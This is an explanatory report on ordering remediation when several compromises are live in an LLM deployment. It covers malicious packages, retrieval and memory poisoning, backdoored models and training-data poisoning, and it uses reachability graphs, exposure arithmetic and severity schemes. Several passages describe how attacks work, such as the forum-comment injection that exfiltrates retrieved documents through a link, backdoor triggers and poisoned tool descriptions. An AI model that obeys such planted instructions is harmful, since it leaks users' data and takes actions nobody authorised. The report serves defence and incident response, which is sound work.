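# Prioritising remediation when several data and supply-chain compromises are live at once in an LLM deployment

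## The parts of an LLM deployment and how each can be compromised

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Organisations rarely run one on its own. An LLM deployment also includes software that looks up documents, calls other programs and keeps notes on earlier conversations. Most of that software, and usually the model itself, comes from outside the organisation, and attackers can tamper with all of it. A compromise is a malicious change already present in the system or its supply chain. Remediation means stopping the harm, removing the change and repairing the damage. When a security team finds several compromises live in the same deployment, it has to decide which to deal with first, and a sensible order depends on what each attacker changed and where that part sits in the system.

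### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a retailer's support assistant whether she can still return a kettle. The application (the chat window and the program behind it) checks who she is. To look up the company's rules on returns, it sends her question through a gateway to an embedding model. The gateway is software that routes requests between applications and model providers, and it usually holds the provider keys. The embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The application uses the question's list to search the retrieval store, an index of the company's documents cut into passages, and fetches the few passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

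Next the application assembles the prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the fetched passages, any notes from memory about this customer, and her question. The model receives all of this as one run of text, and nothing in it reliably separates the developer's instructions from the contents of a document. A sentence that an attacker plants in a returns policy can therefore work as a command. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives through outside content rather than from the user.

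The prompt goes through the gateway again, this time to the main model, which may run on the retailer's own machines or at a provider. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a function that looks up an order or pays a refund. The application runs the tool with its own credentials, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, perhaps several times. A system that lets the model choose its steps and tools in this way is called an agent. When the model returns an answer, the application shows it to the customer and may write a note to memory, which will appear in the prompt when she comes back.

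The parts of this path have very different privileges. A planted sentence in the retrieval store can act only through the model, so the model's output and tools limit what it can do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same string can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Malicious code inside the gateway's process can read the provider keys directly, without going through the model.

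### Where the parts come from

The supply side is behind the request path and provides artifacts, the files that the deployment installs or loads. Packages are libraries of ready-made code that developers download from public registries, often without choosing each one, because installing a package also installs those it depends on. A container image bundles packages, application code and operating-system files into a unit that a server can start. A model file holds the weights, which are the numbers that training produced. It usually comes with a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model, and a template that lays out the messages in a conversation. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without retraining the whole model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list tampered weights, malicious adapters, unsafe model code, manipulated tokenizers and vulnerable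 dependencies among the typical weaknesses at this stage.

Two other supplies consist of data. Fine-tuning data are the examples a team uses to train an existing model further for a task. Document feeds fill the retrieval store with content from wikis, ticket systems, shared drives and web pages.

These supplies enter the system on different schedules. Packages and images arrive when somebody builds or deploys the software, and a new model file or adapter arrives with an upgrade. Fine-tuning data enter only when a training job runs. A document feed may change every hour without a release or review, which makes it the easiest way in for an outsider. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's attacker models assume that tampering with a package or tokenizer requires access to the supply chain. Poisoning a retrieval store may require only control of a web page, PDF, email or support ticket that the system will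 later fetch.

### Four kinds of compromise

A malicious artifact that runs code is the most familiar of the four because it works like ordinary malware. The attacker has added code to a package, a container image or a model file in a format that can carry code. Attackers have hit several packages this way, including LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. The code runs when the deployment installs, imports or loads the artifact, with no user request needed, and it has the same access as the process it runs in. It runs again if the deployment restarts from the same image. Restarting from a clean image removes the code, but the attacker still has any key the code has already sent them.

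In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants content in the retrieval store so that the application fetches it and the model's answers or actions change. Memory poisoning does the same through an agent's stored notes. Neither changes the model or the software. The planted text takes effect whenever a request pulls it into the prompt, which could happen on every question about refunds or not at all for a month. A restart clears notes that the application held only for one session, but not the retrieval store or any long-term memory. Poisoned records persist there and are hard to clean out, according to the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body.

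A backdoored model has hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. CoSAI gives the example of a secret phrase that makes a model classify harmful content as safe. The attacker creates the backdoor by changing the weights or supplying an adapter that effectively changes them. Without the trigger, the model may behave like a clean one. Restarting the model doesn't remove the backdoor, because it loads the same weights again.

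Data poisoning means planting examples in training or fine-tuning data so that the resulting model misbehaves. In CoSAI's illustration, a batch of fake reviews leads a model to favour certain products. The planted examples don't affect the live system until someone trains a model on them and deploys it. After that, restarting the system or deleting the examples won't change the trained model.

Data poisoning and backdoors overlap, since planting training examples is one way to create a backdoor. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat backdoors as a special case of poisoning. The distinction is still useful to a response team, because the team can delete bad examples it finds before training but has to replace a model already trained on them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also warn that the word "poisoning" is too vague by itself, because the target may be pretraining data, a retrieval store, a tool description,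 an agent's memory or even the monitoring logs.

One compromise can also cause another. Malicious code on the machine that builds the index can write anything into the retrieval store, and a poisoned support ticket may end up in a later fine-tuning set. CoSAI advises teams to track which user inputs enter training data for a related reason. Two entries on a list of findings may therefore come from a single attack, and cleaning the retrieval store is wasted effort while the malicious code that writes to it is still running.

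The division also matters for staffing. CoSAI sorts AI security incidents into five domains, and the nearest entries for these four kinds each fall into a different one: dependency exploitation under infrastructure, indirect prompt injection under deployment, backdoors under models, and data poisoning under data. Different people usually look after these domains. In *When the Playbook Breaks*, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) list at least four natural owners for an AI incident (the security operations centre, the AI platform team, the application's owner and the privacy or legal office) and warn that no one responds unless their roles have been settled beforehand.

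### How a live compromise differs from a vulnerability

A confirmed compromise has to be prioritised differently from the vulnerabilities already in most security teams' queues. A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody might exploit, so its place in the queue depends heavily on how likely that is. With a confirmed compromise, the attacker has already acted, so the team has to ask how fast the compromise does harm and whether anyone can undo that harm.

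Invented figures show how much the expected losses from an unexploited flaw and a live compromise can differ. If a flaw has a 5 per cent chance of being exploited in a year, and exploitation would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $50,000 a year, or about $960 for each week it is left unfixed. A compromise that causes $1,000 of harm an hour costs $168,000 over the same week. A compromise's harm rate is its expected loss per hour while it stays uncontained, and a vulnerability queue has no column for this figure.

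Reversibility is harder to express as a rate. A team can restore deleted records from a clean backup and revoke a stolen key, but it cannot recall copied customer data or advice that a customer has already followed. Harm also doesn't always accrue steadily. A malicious package that copies every key in its first minute may do nothing afterwards. Further loss then depends on how long the keys keep working, so replacing them achieves much more than deleting the package.

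Likelihood still matters, because a suspected backdoor may not exist and a real one does no harm until its trigger appears. But these uncertainties differ from the one in the vulnerability queue. A team can examine the system to reduce its doubt about whether a backdoor is present, but examining a flaw can't settle whether an attacker will ever try to exploit it.

### The stages of response

The usual reference for American organisations is Special Publication 800-61 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now in its third revision. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) arranges the work under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover ongoing preparation. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response, and Respond includes both containment and eradication. In practice, a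 team has to detect an incident, contain it, eradicate it and recover from it.

Detection means noticing signs of a compromise, analysing them and declaring an incident when they meet the team's criteria. Containment means stopping further harm without yet removing the cause. Eradication removes the cause, for example by rebuilding a host, an index or a model. Nelson and colleagues describe containment as preventing an incident from expanding and eradication as mitigating its effects, though the eradication measures they list (deleting malware, disabling breached accounts, fixing exploited vulnerabilities) mostly address causes. Separating the two by whether the cause is removed is more useful for LLM systems, where a team can often stop the harm long before it can remove the cause.

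Recovery means returning the system to normal service and confirming that it works. NIST recommends checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them. This is especially important for a retrieval store, because restoring a backup made after a poisoned document arrived will also restore the document.

CoSAI, a project of the international standards consortium OASIS Open, adapts these stages to AI systems. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) credits more than 40 industry partners, with Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the main sponsors. Several other sponsors, such as Palo Alto Networks and Trend Micro, sell security products. The framework's title page is dated 27 October 2025, but a later line says the governing board approved it on 27 October 2026. The 2026 date is a mistake, since OASIS Open announced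 the published framework on 18 November 2025. CoSAI issued the framework outside the OASIS standards track, so it is guidance that a team may adapt and sets no compliance requirements.

To contain an incident, CoSAI's framework suggests swapping in a safe snapshot, revoking leaked keys, quarantining a data source or disabling an agent's tools. Eradication includes removing poisoned data and rebuilding the embeddings, or rolling the model back to a secure version. For recovery, the framework proposes restoring or retraining from a trusted baseline and testing the result before it goes live. It also calls for forensic copies, including the state of the vector database and the model weights, before containment begins. This is sound advice, but making the copies delays containment when time is short.

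A team can contain a compromise in an LLM system without switching the whole system off. Meghnagi and colleagues, consultants at Deloitte Italy, recommend graduated measures, so that a team could cut an agent's access to one connector in minutes without redeploying the application. Retraining a model or re-indexing a large document collection takes much more work. A short-handed team may therefore be able to contain several compromises in the time it would take to eradicate one.

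### Too few people and too few facts

Nelson and colleagues say teams should not handle incidents first come, first served, because resources are limited. They call assessing an incident's risk and prioritising it correctly "perhaps the most critical decision points" in the process. The factors they suggest include how critical the asset is, the effect on operations and data, how far the attack has progressed, who is behind it, and how recoverable the damage is. They leave the weighting to each organisation. That is reasonable in a document for every sector, but a team with both a bad package and a poisoned index still has to work out which to fix first.

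Such collisions have probably become more common. According to the current revision, incidents were relatively rare when NIST issued the previous one in 2012, and a response was usually over within a day or two. Incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so work on one incident will often overlap with the next.

The team must also choose an order before it knows the nature and extent of the compromises. Nelson and colleagues note that determining the magnitude of an incident is often one of the hardest parts of a response, and a superficial check can leave the attack running on machines that nobody examined. This is harder still in LLM systems. Meghnagi and colleagues observe that the same malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next, so investigators have to reconstruct events from interaction logs and cannot count on reproducing them. In network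 traffic, a successful attack on a chatbot can look like an ordinary request and reply. If the application never logged which passages it retrieved, the team may be unable to find out how many customers received the planted passage.

Each kind of compromise leaves different facts unknown. For a bad package, the team may not know whether the affected version ran in production or which keys it could read. For poisoned documents, they often don't know how many requests fetched them. They may not know what triggers a suspected backdoor, or whether it exists at all, and they may not know how many models were trained on tainted data. The engineers who could find out are usually the ones who would have to rotate the keys and rebuild the index, so while they investigate one compromise, another may still be doing harm.

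## Working out which compromises can reach a given system

A live compromise can harm a deployment only if it has reach, meaning a connection to data, money, tools or credentials that matter there. A team that learns of a malicious package, a planted document and a suspect model on the same morning may be able to take one of them off the urgent list within an hour, for example because the package is on a test server with no keys or because no production system loads the model. To check for reach, the team needs a diagram of the system, records to check the diagram against, and estimates where records are missing.

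### Drawing the system as a graph

The drawing is a directed graph, which consists of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). The nodes are packages, images, model files, datasets, document stores, running services and anything else an attacker would want to reach. Six relations connect almost everything in an LLM deployment. The examples come from the retailer's support assistant.

| Relation | Example | Way the attacker's influence travels | Where to look it up |
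|---|---|---|---|
| installs | The gateway installs a networking library | Library to gateway | Package inventory |
| loads | The model server loads an adapter | Adapter to server | Deployment settings, file fingerprints |
| retrieves from | The application retrieves from the returns-policy index | Index to prompt | Index history, retrieval log |
| trains on | A fine-tuning job trains on old support chats | Chats to new model | Training-run record |
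| calls | The assistant calls the refund tool | Both ways | Tool settings, call log |
| holds a credential for | The gateway holds a key to the provider account | Gateway to account | Secrets manager, access policy |

The third column is there because a relation is often worded in the opposite direction to the one in which harm spreads. For example, "the gateway installs a library" reads from gateway to library, but malicious code in the library harms the gateway. The safest approach is to draw every arrow in the direction the attacker's influence travels and label it with the relation.

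"Calls" needs an arrow in each direction. A model that follows a planted instruction can send the refund tool an order number chosen by the attacker, and a poisoned tool can send instructions back in its reply. A poisoned tool may also affect the agent without running. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that an agent's prompt can include the descriptions of several connected tools. A malicious description can then change how the agent uses a different, trusted tool.

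Next the team marks each compromised node and follows the arrows outward. From a malicious library in the gateway, the path runs to the gateway itself, then to the provider account and the money behind it. A planted returns policy passes through the document feed, the retrieval store, the prompt, the model and the refund tool before it reaches a payment. A path that ends somewhere harmless can wait, but it's easy to misjudge what is harmless. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an eavesdropper reconstructs personal data from vector-search queries, even though the vectors look like meaningless numbers. The traffic to a retrieval store therefore belongs among the things of value.

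The graph also has to cover a period, not just the present. If the gateway ran the bad library from Monday to Wednesday, a graph of the system on Friday shows no path, although the attacker may still hold the key. The team should graph the system from the earliest plausible date of the compromise onward and keep any stolen credential on the graph until someone revokes it. Removing a compromise at its source doesn't necessarily cut a path either. MITRE notes that installed copies of a poisoned tool may keep misbehaving after its registry listing disappears.

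*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped real attacks on OpenClaw, an agent that works without continuous human oversight. The investigators drew the flow of each attack and looked for chokepoints, which are techniques the attackers relied on. A team with several live compromises can look for shared nodes on its own graph in the same way before deciding which path to cut.

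### Four conditions on every path

An arrow shows only that harm could travel that way. Whether it does depends on four conditions.

To affect a system, a compromised item must first be present in the system or its supply chain. The system must then load or ingest it, so a package sitting unused in a download cache doesn't qualify. The item must next become active, which happens when code runs, a search retrieves a passage, or a trigger appears in the input. Finally, the activation must have a consequence, such as a stolen key or a wrongful refund.

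NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* describes much the same sequence from the attacker's side, as stages called recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. Its example is a question-answering application that indexes comments from a developer forum. An attacker posts a comment with instructions hidden in invisible characters (presence), and an ingestion worker copies it into the vector database (loading). When another user asks a related question, the application retrieves the comment, and the model follows the hidden instructions and puts the other retrieved documents into a web link (activation). The user's browser tries to load the link, which sends the documents to the attacker's server (consequence).

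The application in this example has no tools that act on the world, but a browser that displays its answer may be enough to meet the last condition. Lacking such tools is therefore weak evidence that the condition fails. A team can block a path by removing one condition, even if the others still hold. NVIDIA suggests stripping web addresses from the model's output or having the page block requests to unknown sites. Either would stop this leak with the comment still in the database, although the comment could still mislead users by causing a wrong answer.

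NVIDIA's poison stage combines presence and loading, but responders should treat them separately. Pausing ingestion is enough if the bad comment is still in the feed, but once it has reached the index, somebody has to find and remove it.

Compromises that look alike can also activate at different times. According to MITRE, an unsafe model artifact may execute when a user loads it, when the serving software starts, or only when a request arrives. If it executes on loading, the harm may be complete before the model answers anything, so a lack of user traffic in the logs does not rule it out.

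For each path, the team marks each condition as yes, no or unknown and records the evidence beside it. A path stays open unless at least one condition has a well-supported no. Missing logs count as unknown. This rule is demanding, since an old system with poor logs will keep many paths open, but the alternative is to treat missing records as evidence that the compromise cannot reach the system.

### Estimating exposure

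Some paths will remain open, and they won't all matter equally. For a path that user requests activate, the chance that one request ends in harm is a product:

P(present) × P(loaded, given present) × P(activated, given loaded) × P(consequence, given activated)

Each factor assumes that all the earlier conditions hold. Multiplying the first three by the number of requests gives the exposure, which is how often the compromise is activated. The fourth is the share of activations that do any harm. Severity covers how much harm each of those activations does. For code that runs when a machine installs or starts it, the team should count hosts and starts instead of requests.

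The figures in this example are invented. The retailer's assistant handles 10,000 requests a day, and 2 per cent of them (200) concern refunds. The team has found a planted passage in the live index, so presence and loading are certain. The search returns the passage for 90 per cent of refund questions and for nothing else, giving 180 activations a day. The application offers the refund tool on every refund question and on no others. If the model follows the passage half the time when the tool is available, the attacker gets 90 bad refunds a day.

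Suppose an analyst works from overall averages and treats the conditions as independent. The search returns the passage in 1.8 per cent of all requests, the refund tool is available in 2 per cent, and the model follows the passage half the time. Multiplying these rates by 10,000 daily requests gives 1.8 bad refunds a day. This estimate is too low by a factor of fifty because the same questions bring up both the passage and the tool.

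Attackers can arrange this kind of overlap. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* notes that an attacker may target planted content so that it always surfaces for a particular query. Multiplying averages can also overstate the overlap. If a tenth of a company's servers have a bad package and a tenth hold provider keys, multiplying gives 1 per cent with both. The true figure is zero if the company never puts keys on machines that install the package, and 10 per cent if the servers with the package are the gateways that hold the keys.

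Presence and loading are usually facts about the whole system, so they don't change from one request to the next. If the team had thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the passage was in the index, the expected loss would have been 45 bad refunds a day. But the actual number would be either 90 or none, and the team could find out which by searching the index once. A team with an uncertain estimate should therefore identify which factor makes it uncertain, because checking that factor may be easier than arguing about the average.

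### Which compromises reach which systems

Before drawing a full graph, a team can rule out some paths from the type of system alone. The table lists five common types. The last row covers only data that the team itself trains on. Poison in a provider's or publisher's training data arrives inside the finished model, so it belongs in the row for backdoored models.

| | Hosted model alone | Hosted model with retrieval | Self-hosted open weights | Fine-tuned model | Agent with tools and memory |
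|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious artifact that runs code | Reaches the application and gateway, with their keys and prompts | Also reaches the indexer and its document logins | Also reaches the model server, through a package, image or model file | Also reaches the training machine and its data | Also reaches tool servers and their credentials |
| Poisoned retrieval store or memory | Empty: nothing stored to poison | Planted passages reach answers | Empty until someone adds retrieval | Empty until someone adds retrieval | Planted passages and notes reach tool actions |
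| Backdoored model | Possible, but the customer can't inspect the weights | The same, and a retrieved passage can carry the trigger | Possible in weights or an adapter, which the team can examine and replace | Possible in the base model or an adapter | Possible, and a trigger can set off a tool call |
| Poisoned training data | Empty: the team trains nothing | Empty: the model reads documents without training on them | Empty: the publisher did the training | Reaches the new model | Empty unless conversations feed later training |

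Seven of the twenty cells are empty because no edge of the right kind exists. A planted document can't reach a hosted model that has no retrieval or memory unless a user pastes it in, and then the effect normally stops at that user's conversation. Tainted support chats can't affect a model that nobody trains on them. A team that finds such chats in an archive but has no fine-tuning job can deal with them later, provided it stops anyone from starting one in the meantime.

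The malicious-artifact row has no empty cells, because even the simplest customer of a hosted model calls it from a program that installs packages and holds a key.

A small design change can fill an empty cell. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, describes systems by their stage, use case and seven design choices. The six choices that apply to a running agent give 1,728 combinations, so five columns are only a rough guide. One of those choices is continuous learning. If a chatbot learns from user feedback, it gains a "trains on" edge from its users to its model, which fills the bottom-left cell. Teams sometimes add a feature like this without thinking of it as a training pipeline.

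A hosted model could be backdoored, but the customer usually has no way to check, so the cells for this compromise should read "unknown, with the provider". A customer normally can't examine the provider's weights, its training data or the packages on its servers, and may not see instructions that the provider adds to the prompt. Some providers also offer a model name that points to whichever version is current, so the model can change without the customer changing anything. The customer can ask for a fixed version, run the same test questions every day, question the provider and keep a second provider ready, but none of these steps settles whether a backdoor exists. An unknown with no specific grounds for suspicion doesn't belong on the incident list, because otherwise every hosted system would always be on it.

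A team that hosts its own model has the files, but checking only the weights can miss a compromise. MITRE describes an attack that leaves the weights untouched and changes the template or tokenizer settings stored in the same file.

### CoSAI's five patterns and the ATLAS labels

CoSAI's incident response framework divides LLM systems into five architecture patterns, which could save some of the work of drawing a system diagram. The patterns are a basic LLM, an LLM with memory, retrieval-augmented generation, an agent, and an agent with retrieval. The framework lists the components of each pattern, from six for the basic LLM to fifteen for the agent with retrieval, and assigns tactics and techniques to each component under the heading of ATLAS.

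The component lists are useful for checking that a graph has no missing nodes, because they include parts that people forget, such as the indexing pipeline and the feedback loop through which an agent observes the results of its actions. But they don't show the edges between nodes. For example, they list "memory storage" as exposed to poisoning whether or not the agent that reads the memory can spend money.

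The mapping to techniques is less informative than its size suggests, because the five tables have 50 rows between them but only 14 different combinations of techniques. The basic LLM has six of these, memory adds two, retrieval adds four and the agent adds two. The agent with retrieval has the longest table but adds none. Some repetition is natural, since every pattern includes infrastructure and a model, but it means that a team can't tell two patterns apart by their technique labels and has to look at what each component connects to.

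The five tables also omit supply-chain techniques, the most familiar way into a system. The infrastructure rows list evading the model, extracting it and generating adversarial examples, and the rows for tools and frameworks list the abuse of tools and interfaces. A team that worked only from these tables would have no entry for a malicious package or an altered container image. ATLAS does have a family of supply-chain techniques, AML.T0010, with separate entries for AI software, data, models, container registries and agent tools.

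CoSAI's identifiers also differ from those in ATLAS. CoSAI labels prompt injection AT1070 and numbers its tactics from TA1001 to TA1008. In the July 2026 release of ATLAS, prompt injection is AML.T0051, techniques run from AML.T0000 to AML.T0115, and tactics run from AML.TA0000 to AML.TA0015. Four of CoSAI's tactics (poisoning, extraction, manipulation and influence operations) have no ATLAS tactic of the same name. CoSAI's document is also internally inconsistent, since AT1040 means model inversion in the architecture tables and "safety filter bypass" in a case study. A search of ATLAS for CoSAI's codes will find nothing, and an incident report that uses them will confuse its readers.

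More seriously, CoSAI loses distinctions by giving the single label "data poisoning" (AT1050) to information sources, memory, the retrieval system and the data store. ATLAS separates them by where the attacker's content sits, which is where a responder has to remove it. Tainted training data are AML.T0020, and documents planted in an index are AML.T0070. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080) covers instructions planted in an agent's memory or in a conversation thread. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099) covers malicious content left where one of the agent's tools, itself uncompromised, will fetch it. A malicious tool is AML.T0110, and cleaning documents won't help against it.

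ATLAS also records how much evidence there is that a technique works. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defined three levels: feasible, if researchers have shown it to work; demonstrated, if it has succeeded in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system; and realized, if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The July 2026 release rates hiding malware in a model file as realized, but altering a model's weights to change its behaviour as only demonstrated. This is a modest reason to suspect malicious code before altered weights when a downloaded model file looks wrong, but not to doubt a confirmed finding. For example, ATLAS rates overwriting a container image in a registry as only demonstrated, but a team that has found its own image overwritten knows that it has happened.

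### The inventories this needs

The graph can't be better than the records used to build it. CoSAI asks teams to keep inventories of datasets, model artifacts, prompts and dependencies before any incident, and each inventory supplies edges that the others can't.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with their versions. A team can use it to check whether a bad package is present, provided it includes transitive dependencies, the packages that other packages bring in. Attackers target these as well as the packages that developers choose by name. MITRE cites the compromise of the dependency chain for test builds of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, between 25 and 30 December 2022. After an incident like that, a team needs to know which packages each machine installed during those six days. A bill made from today's source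 code won't show this, so teams should keep a dated bill for every build.

An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and should name the base model, adapters, tokenizer, template and training datasets. The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe models and datasets as well as packages.

Names and version labels are not enough to identify a file. Anyone with write access to the registry can move a container tag such as "v1.4" to a different image, and the overwriting attack in ATLAS depends on this. A digest is a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, so any change to the image produces a new digest. If the inventory lists only "gateway v1.4" and not the digest, the team can't tell whether a server fetched the image before or after the attacker replaced it. Matching digests show only that two images are the same, so the team still needs a known good or known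 bad digest for comparison. Pinning an exact version or digest also keeps a deployment from fetching a malicious update by accident, as it did for some LiteLLM users.

Bills of materials contain little information about documents, so the team also needs lineage, a record of where each document came from and where it went. In a retrieval store, each passage should have a record of its source document, when it was ingested and who could edit the source. The system should also log which passages went into the prompt for each answer. The team can then start from one planted document and find its passages, the answers that used them and the customers who saw those answers. NVIDIA recommends tracking data throughout their life cycle to speed up remediation. Training data need an equivalent record of which dataset version went into which training run and which models came out.

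None of these inventories list credentials. An SBOM may show that the gateway contains the bad library, but not which keys the gateway could read. That information comes from the secrets manager and the access policies. Without it, the team can establish that the library is present and loaded, but not the consequences of the compromise.

Inventories also have gaps. A generator that reads only the project's package list will miss libraries that developers copied into the source code, packages that a start-up script installs, and tool servers that an agent downloads on first use. Producing the bill of materials from the finished image helps, but it still misses anything that arrives after the system starts.

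Teams can measure the gaps in their own software bill of materials by sampling running hosts, listing the packages loaded on each, and checking what share appears in the bill. If the hosts load 400 packages and the bill lists 380 of them, it is 95 per cent complete. The chance that a malicious package is missing from the bill is probably higher than one in twenty, because the missing packages mostly arrived outside the normal process, where nobody was checking them, and an attacker may well prefer that route. An average from other organisations would be a poor substitute for this check, because the result depends heavily on the tool that generates the bill and on how each team installs its software.

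### "Not affected" statements

Once a path is closed, someone should record why. Security teams already have a format for this, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). In a VEX statement, a supplier labels a product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation for a particular vulnerability. Software often contains a flawed library without using the flawed part, so these statements save customers from investigating every flaw in every component.

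VEX deals with vulnerabilities, so its accepted reasons for "not affected" need to be reinterpreted when the problem is a live compromise. One reason, that the component is absent, still holds if the supplier checked the whole period of the compromise and not only the current release. Another is that the flawed code is absent, which for a compromise means that the product never included the malicious version.

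The claim that the product never executes the vulnerable code is a much weaker reason here, because a malicious package can run when a machine installs or imports it, whether or not the application uses any of its functions. The claim that the attacker cannot control the vulnerable code fails, because the attacker wrote it. The remaining reason is that existing protections block exploitation. A firewall that stopped the gateway from contacting unknown servers might qualify, if the logs show that the rule was in force at the time and the attacker had no other way out.

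A supplier's "not affected" statement covers only the product as shipped. It doesn't cover the customer's own image, which may combine that product with other packages, or the documents and adapters the customer added. Most planted documents and tainted datasets will never have a public vulnerability number for a supplier to cite.

The team can still use this format for its own findings. An entry might read: "Support assistant, planted returns policy: not affected. The document reached the shared drive on 3 March, but ingestion had been paused since 1 March, and a search of the index found no passage from it. Check again before ingestion restarts." The entry records which condition failed (loading), the evidence for that, and when the answer could change. If the index search hasn't finished, the status is "under investigation" and the team treats the path as open.

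## Severity scores and decision trees

Once a team has ruled out the compromises that can't reach anything valuable, it has to judge how bad the rest are. Nearly all the schemes for ranking flaws were designed for vulnerabilities, and several of their inputs mean little once an attacker is inside. Most security teams already have such a scheme, though, and will be tempted to use it for live compromises too. Some schemes return a severity score, some report on what attackers are doing, and one returns an instruction.

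### CVSS version 4.0

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, rates the technical severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. To get a base score, an analyst answers eleven questions. Five cover how hard the attack is, based on where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, whether it needs special conditions, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something. The other six cover how much the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in any systems beyond it.

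CVSS scores are based on expert judgement. The calculator places the eleven answers in a group of similar combinations and looks up the score that experts gave that group. It subtracts a little if the flaw is milder than the group's worst case. OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, describes this calculation in version 0.5 of its scoring system for AI agents. Scores of 9.0 and above are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, and anything lower is Low.

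In one example from version 0.8 of the same scoring system, OWASP imagines an attacker who slips malicious code into an open-source library for building agents. When the agent starts, the code runs and takes over the host. The attack comes over the internet and needs no privileges or user action. OWASP rates the harm to the host as High on all three counts and the harm to other systems as None. Together, these ratings give a base score of 9.3.

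CVSS also has an optional threat metric, which lowers the score if nobody has published or used an exploit, and optional environmental metrics, which adjust the score to one organisation's systems. The environmental metrics are the most useful part of CVSS for an LLM deployment, because the same library deserves a higher score on a gateway that stores provider keys than on an empty test server, and a team that copies the published base score would score both the same.

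### Evidence of exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability in the next 30 days. A statistical model produces the estimates and updates them daily. They cover attacks anywhere in the world, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a particular company has a 90 per cent chance of being attacked.

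*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) cites earlier studies that found only a weak correlation between CVSS, which scores a flaw's severity, and EPSS, which estimates how likely it is to be exploited. A severe flaw may attract no attackers while a fairly mild one attracts many, so a team ranking unpatched flaws has good reason to use both scores when guessing what attackers will do.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which lists flaws for which it has reliable evidence of real attacks. A flaw is either listed or not, and the catalogue gives no probability or severity.

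Both EPSS and the catalogue depend on CVE numbers, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities. Some malicious code receives one, such as the backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils (CVE-2024-3094). But planted documents and tainted datasets seldom do, so a team that sorts its incidents by EPSS will have no score for most of them.

### A tree that returns an action

Carnegie Mellon University and CISA developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a decision tree instead of scores. Each answer leads to another question, until the last answer leads to a recommended action. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) describes the version that CISA made for government bodies and critical infrastructure.

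CISA's tree has four decision points. The analyst first records whether exploitation is absent, publicly demonstrated or active, then whether an attacker could automate the exploit, and whether a successful attack would give partial or total control. Finally, the analyst rates the effect on the organisation's mission and on public well-being as low, medium or high. Each of the 36 possible combinations leads to one of four labels. "Track" means watching the flaw and fixing it on the normal schedule, while "Track*" means watching it more closely. "Attend" and "Act" mean working faster and involving more senior people.

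An analyst has to answer these questions by hand. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) points out that this is a lot of work for an organisation with thousands of vulnerabilities and proposes that language models do the classifying. With only four live compromises, the work should be manageable. A team that wants a model's help should use one outside the affected deployment, since CoSAI warns that attackers may also target AI tools used for forensic analysis.

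The tree makes an analyst's reasoning easy to check. A manager who disagrees with "Attend" can see which answer led to it, but can't do the same with a score of 7.4. The tree is less useful in an incident because it has only four labels. A confirmed compromise always counts as active exploitation, and the question about automation matters mainly if the attack could spread to other hosts. That leaves six combinations of technical impact and mission, so several serious compromises may well end up with the same label. A team with enough people can reasonably "Act" on all of them, but a small team still has to decide where to begin.

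### AIVSS adds the agent to the score

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) assumes that the same flaw is more dangerous in a system that can act by itself. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to a press release published by the project's co-leader (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

An analyst takes the CVSS 4.0 base score and rates the agent on ten factors, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors are autonomy, control of external tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changeable identity, interaction with other agents and the ability to modify itself. The calculation has two steps:

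Uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift fills part of the gap between the base score and 10. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists and 0.50 if nobody has reported one. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the organisation has tested. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their defences work.

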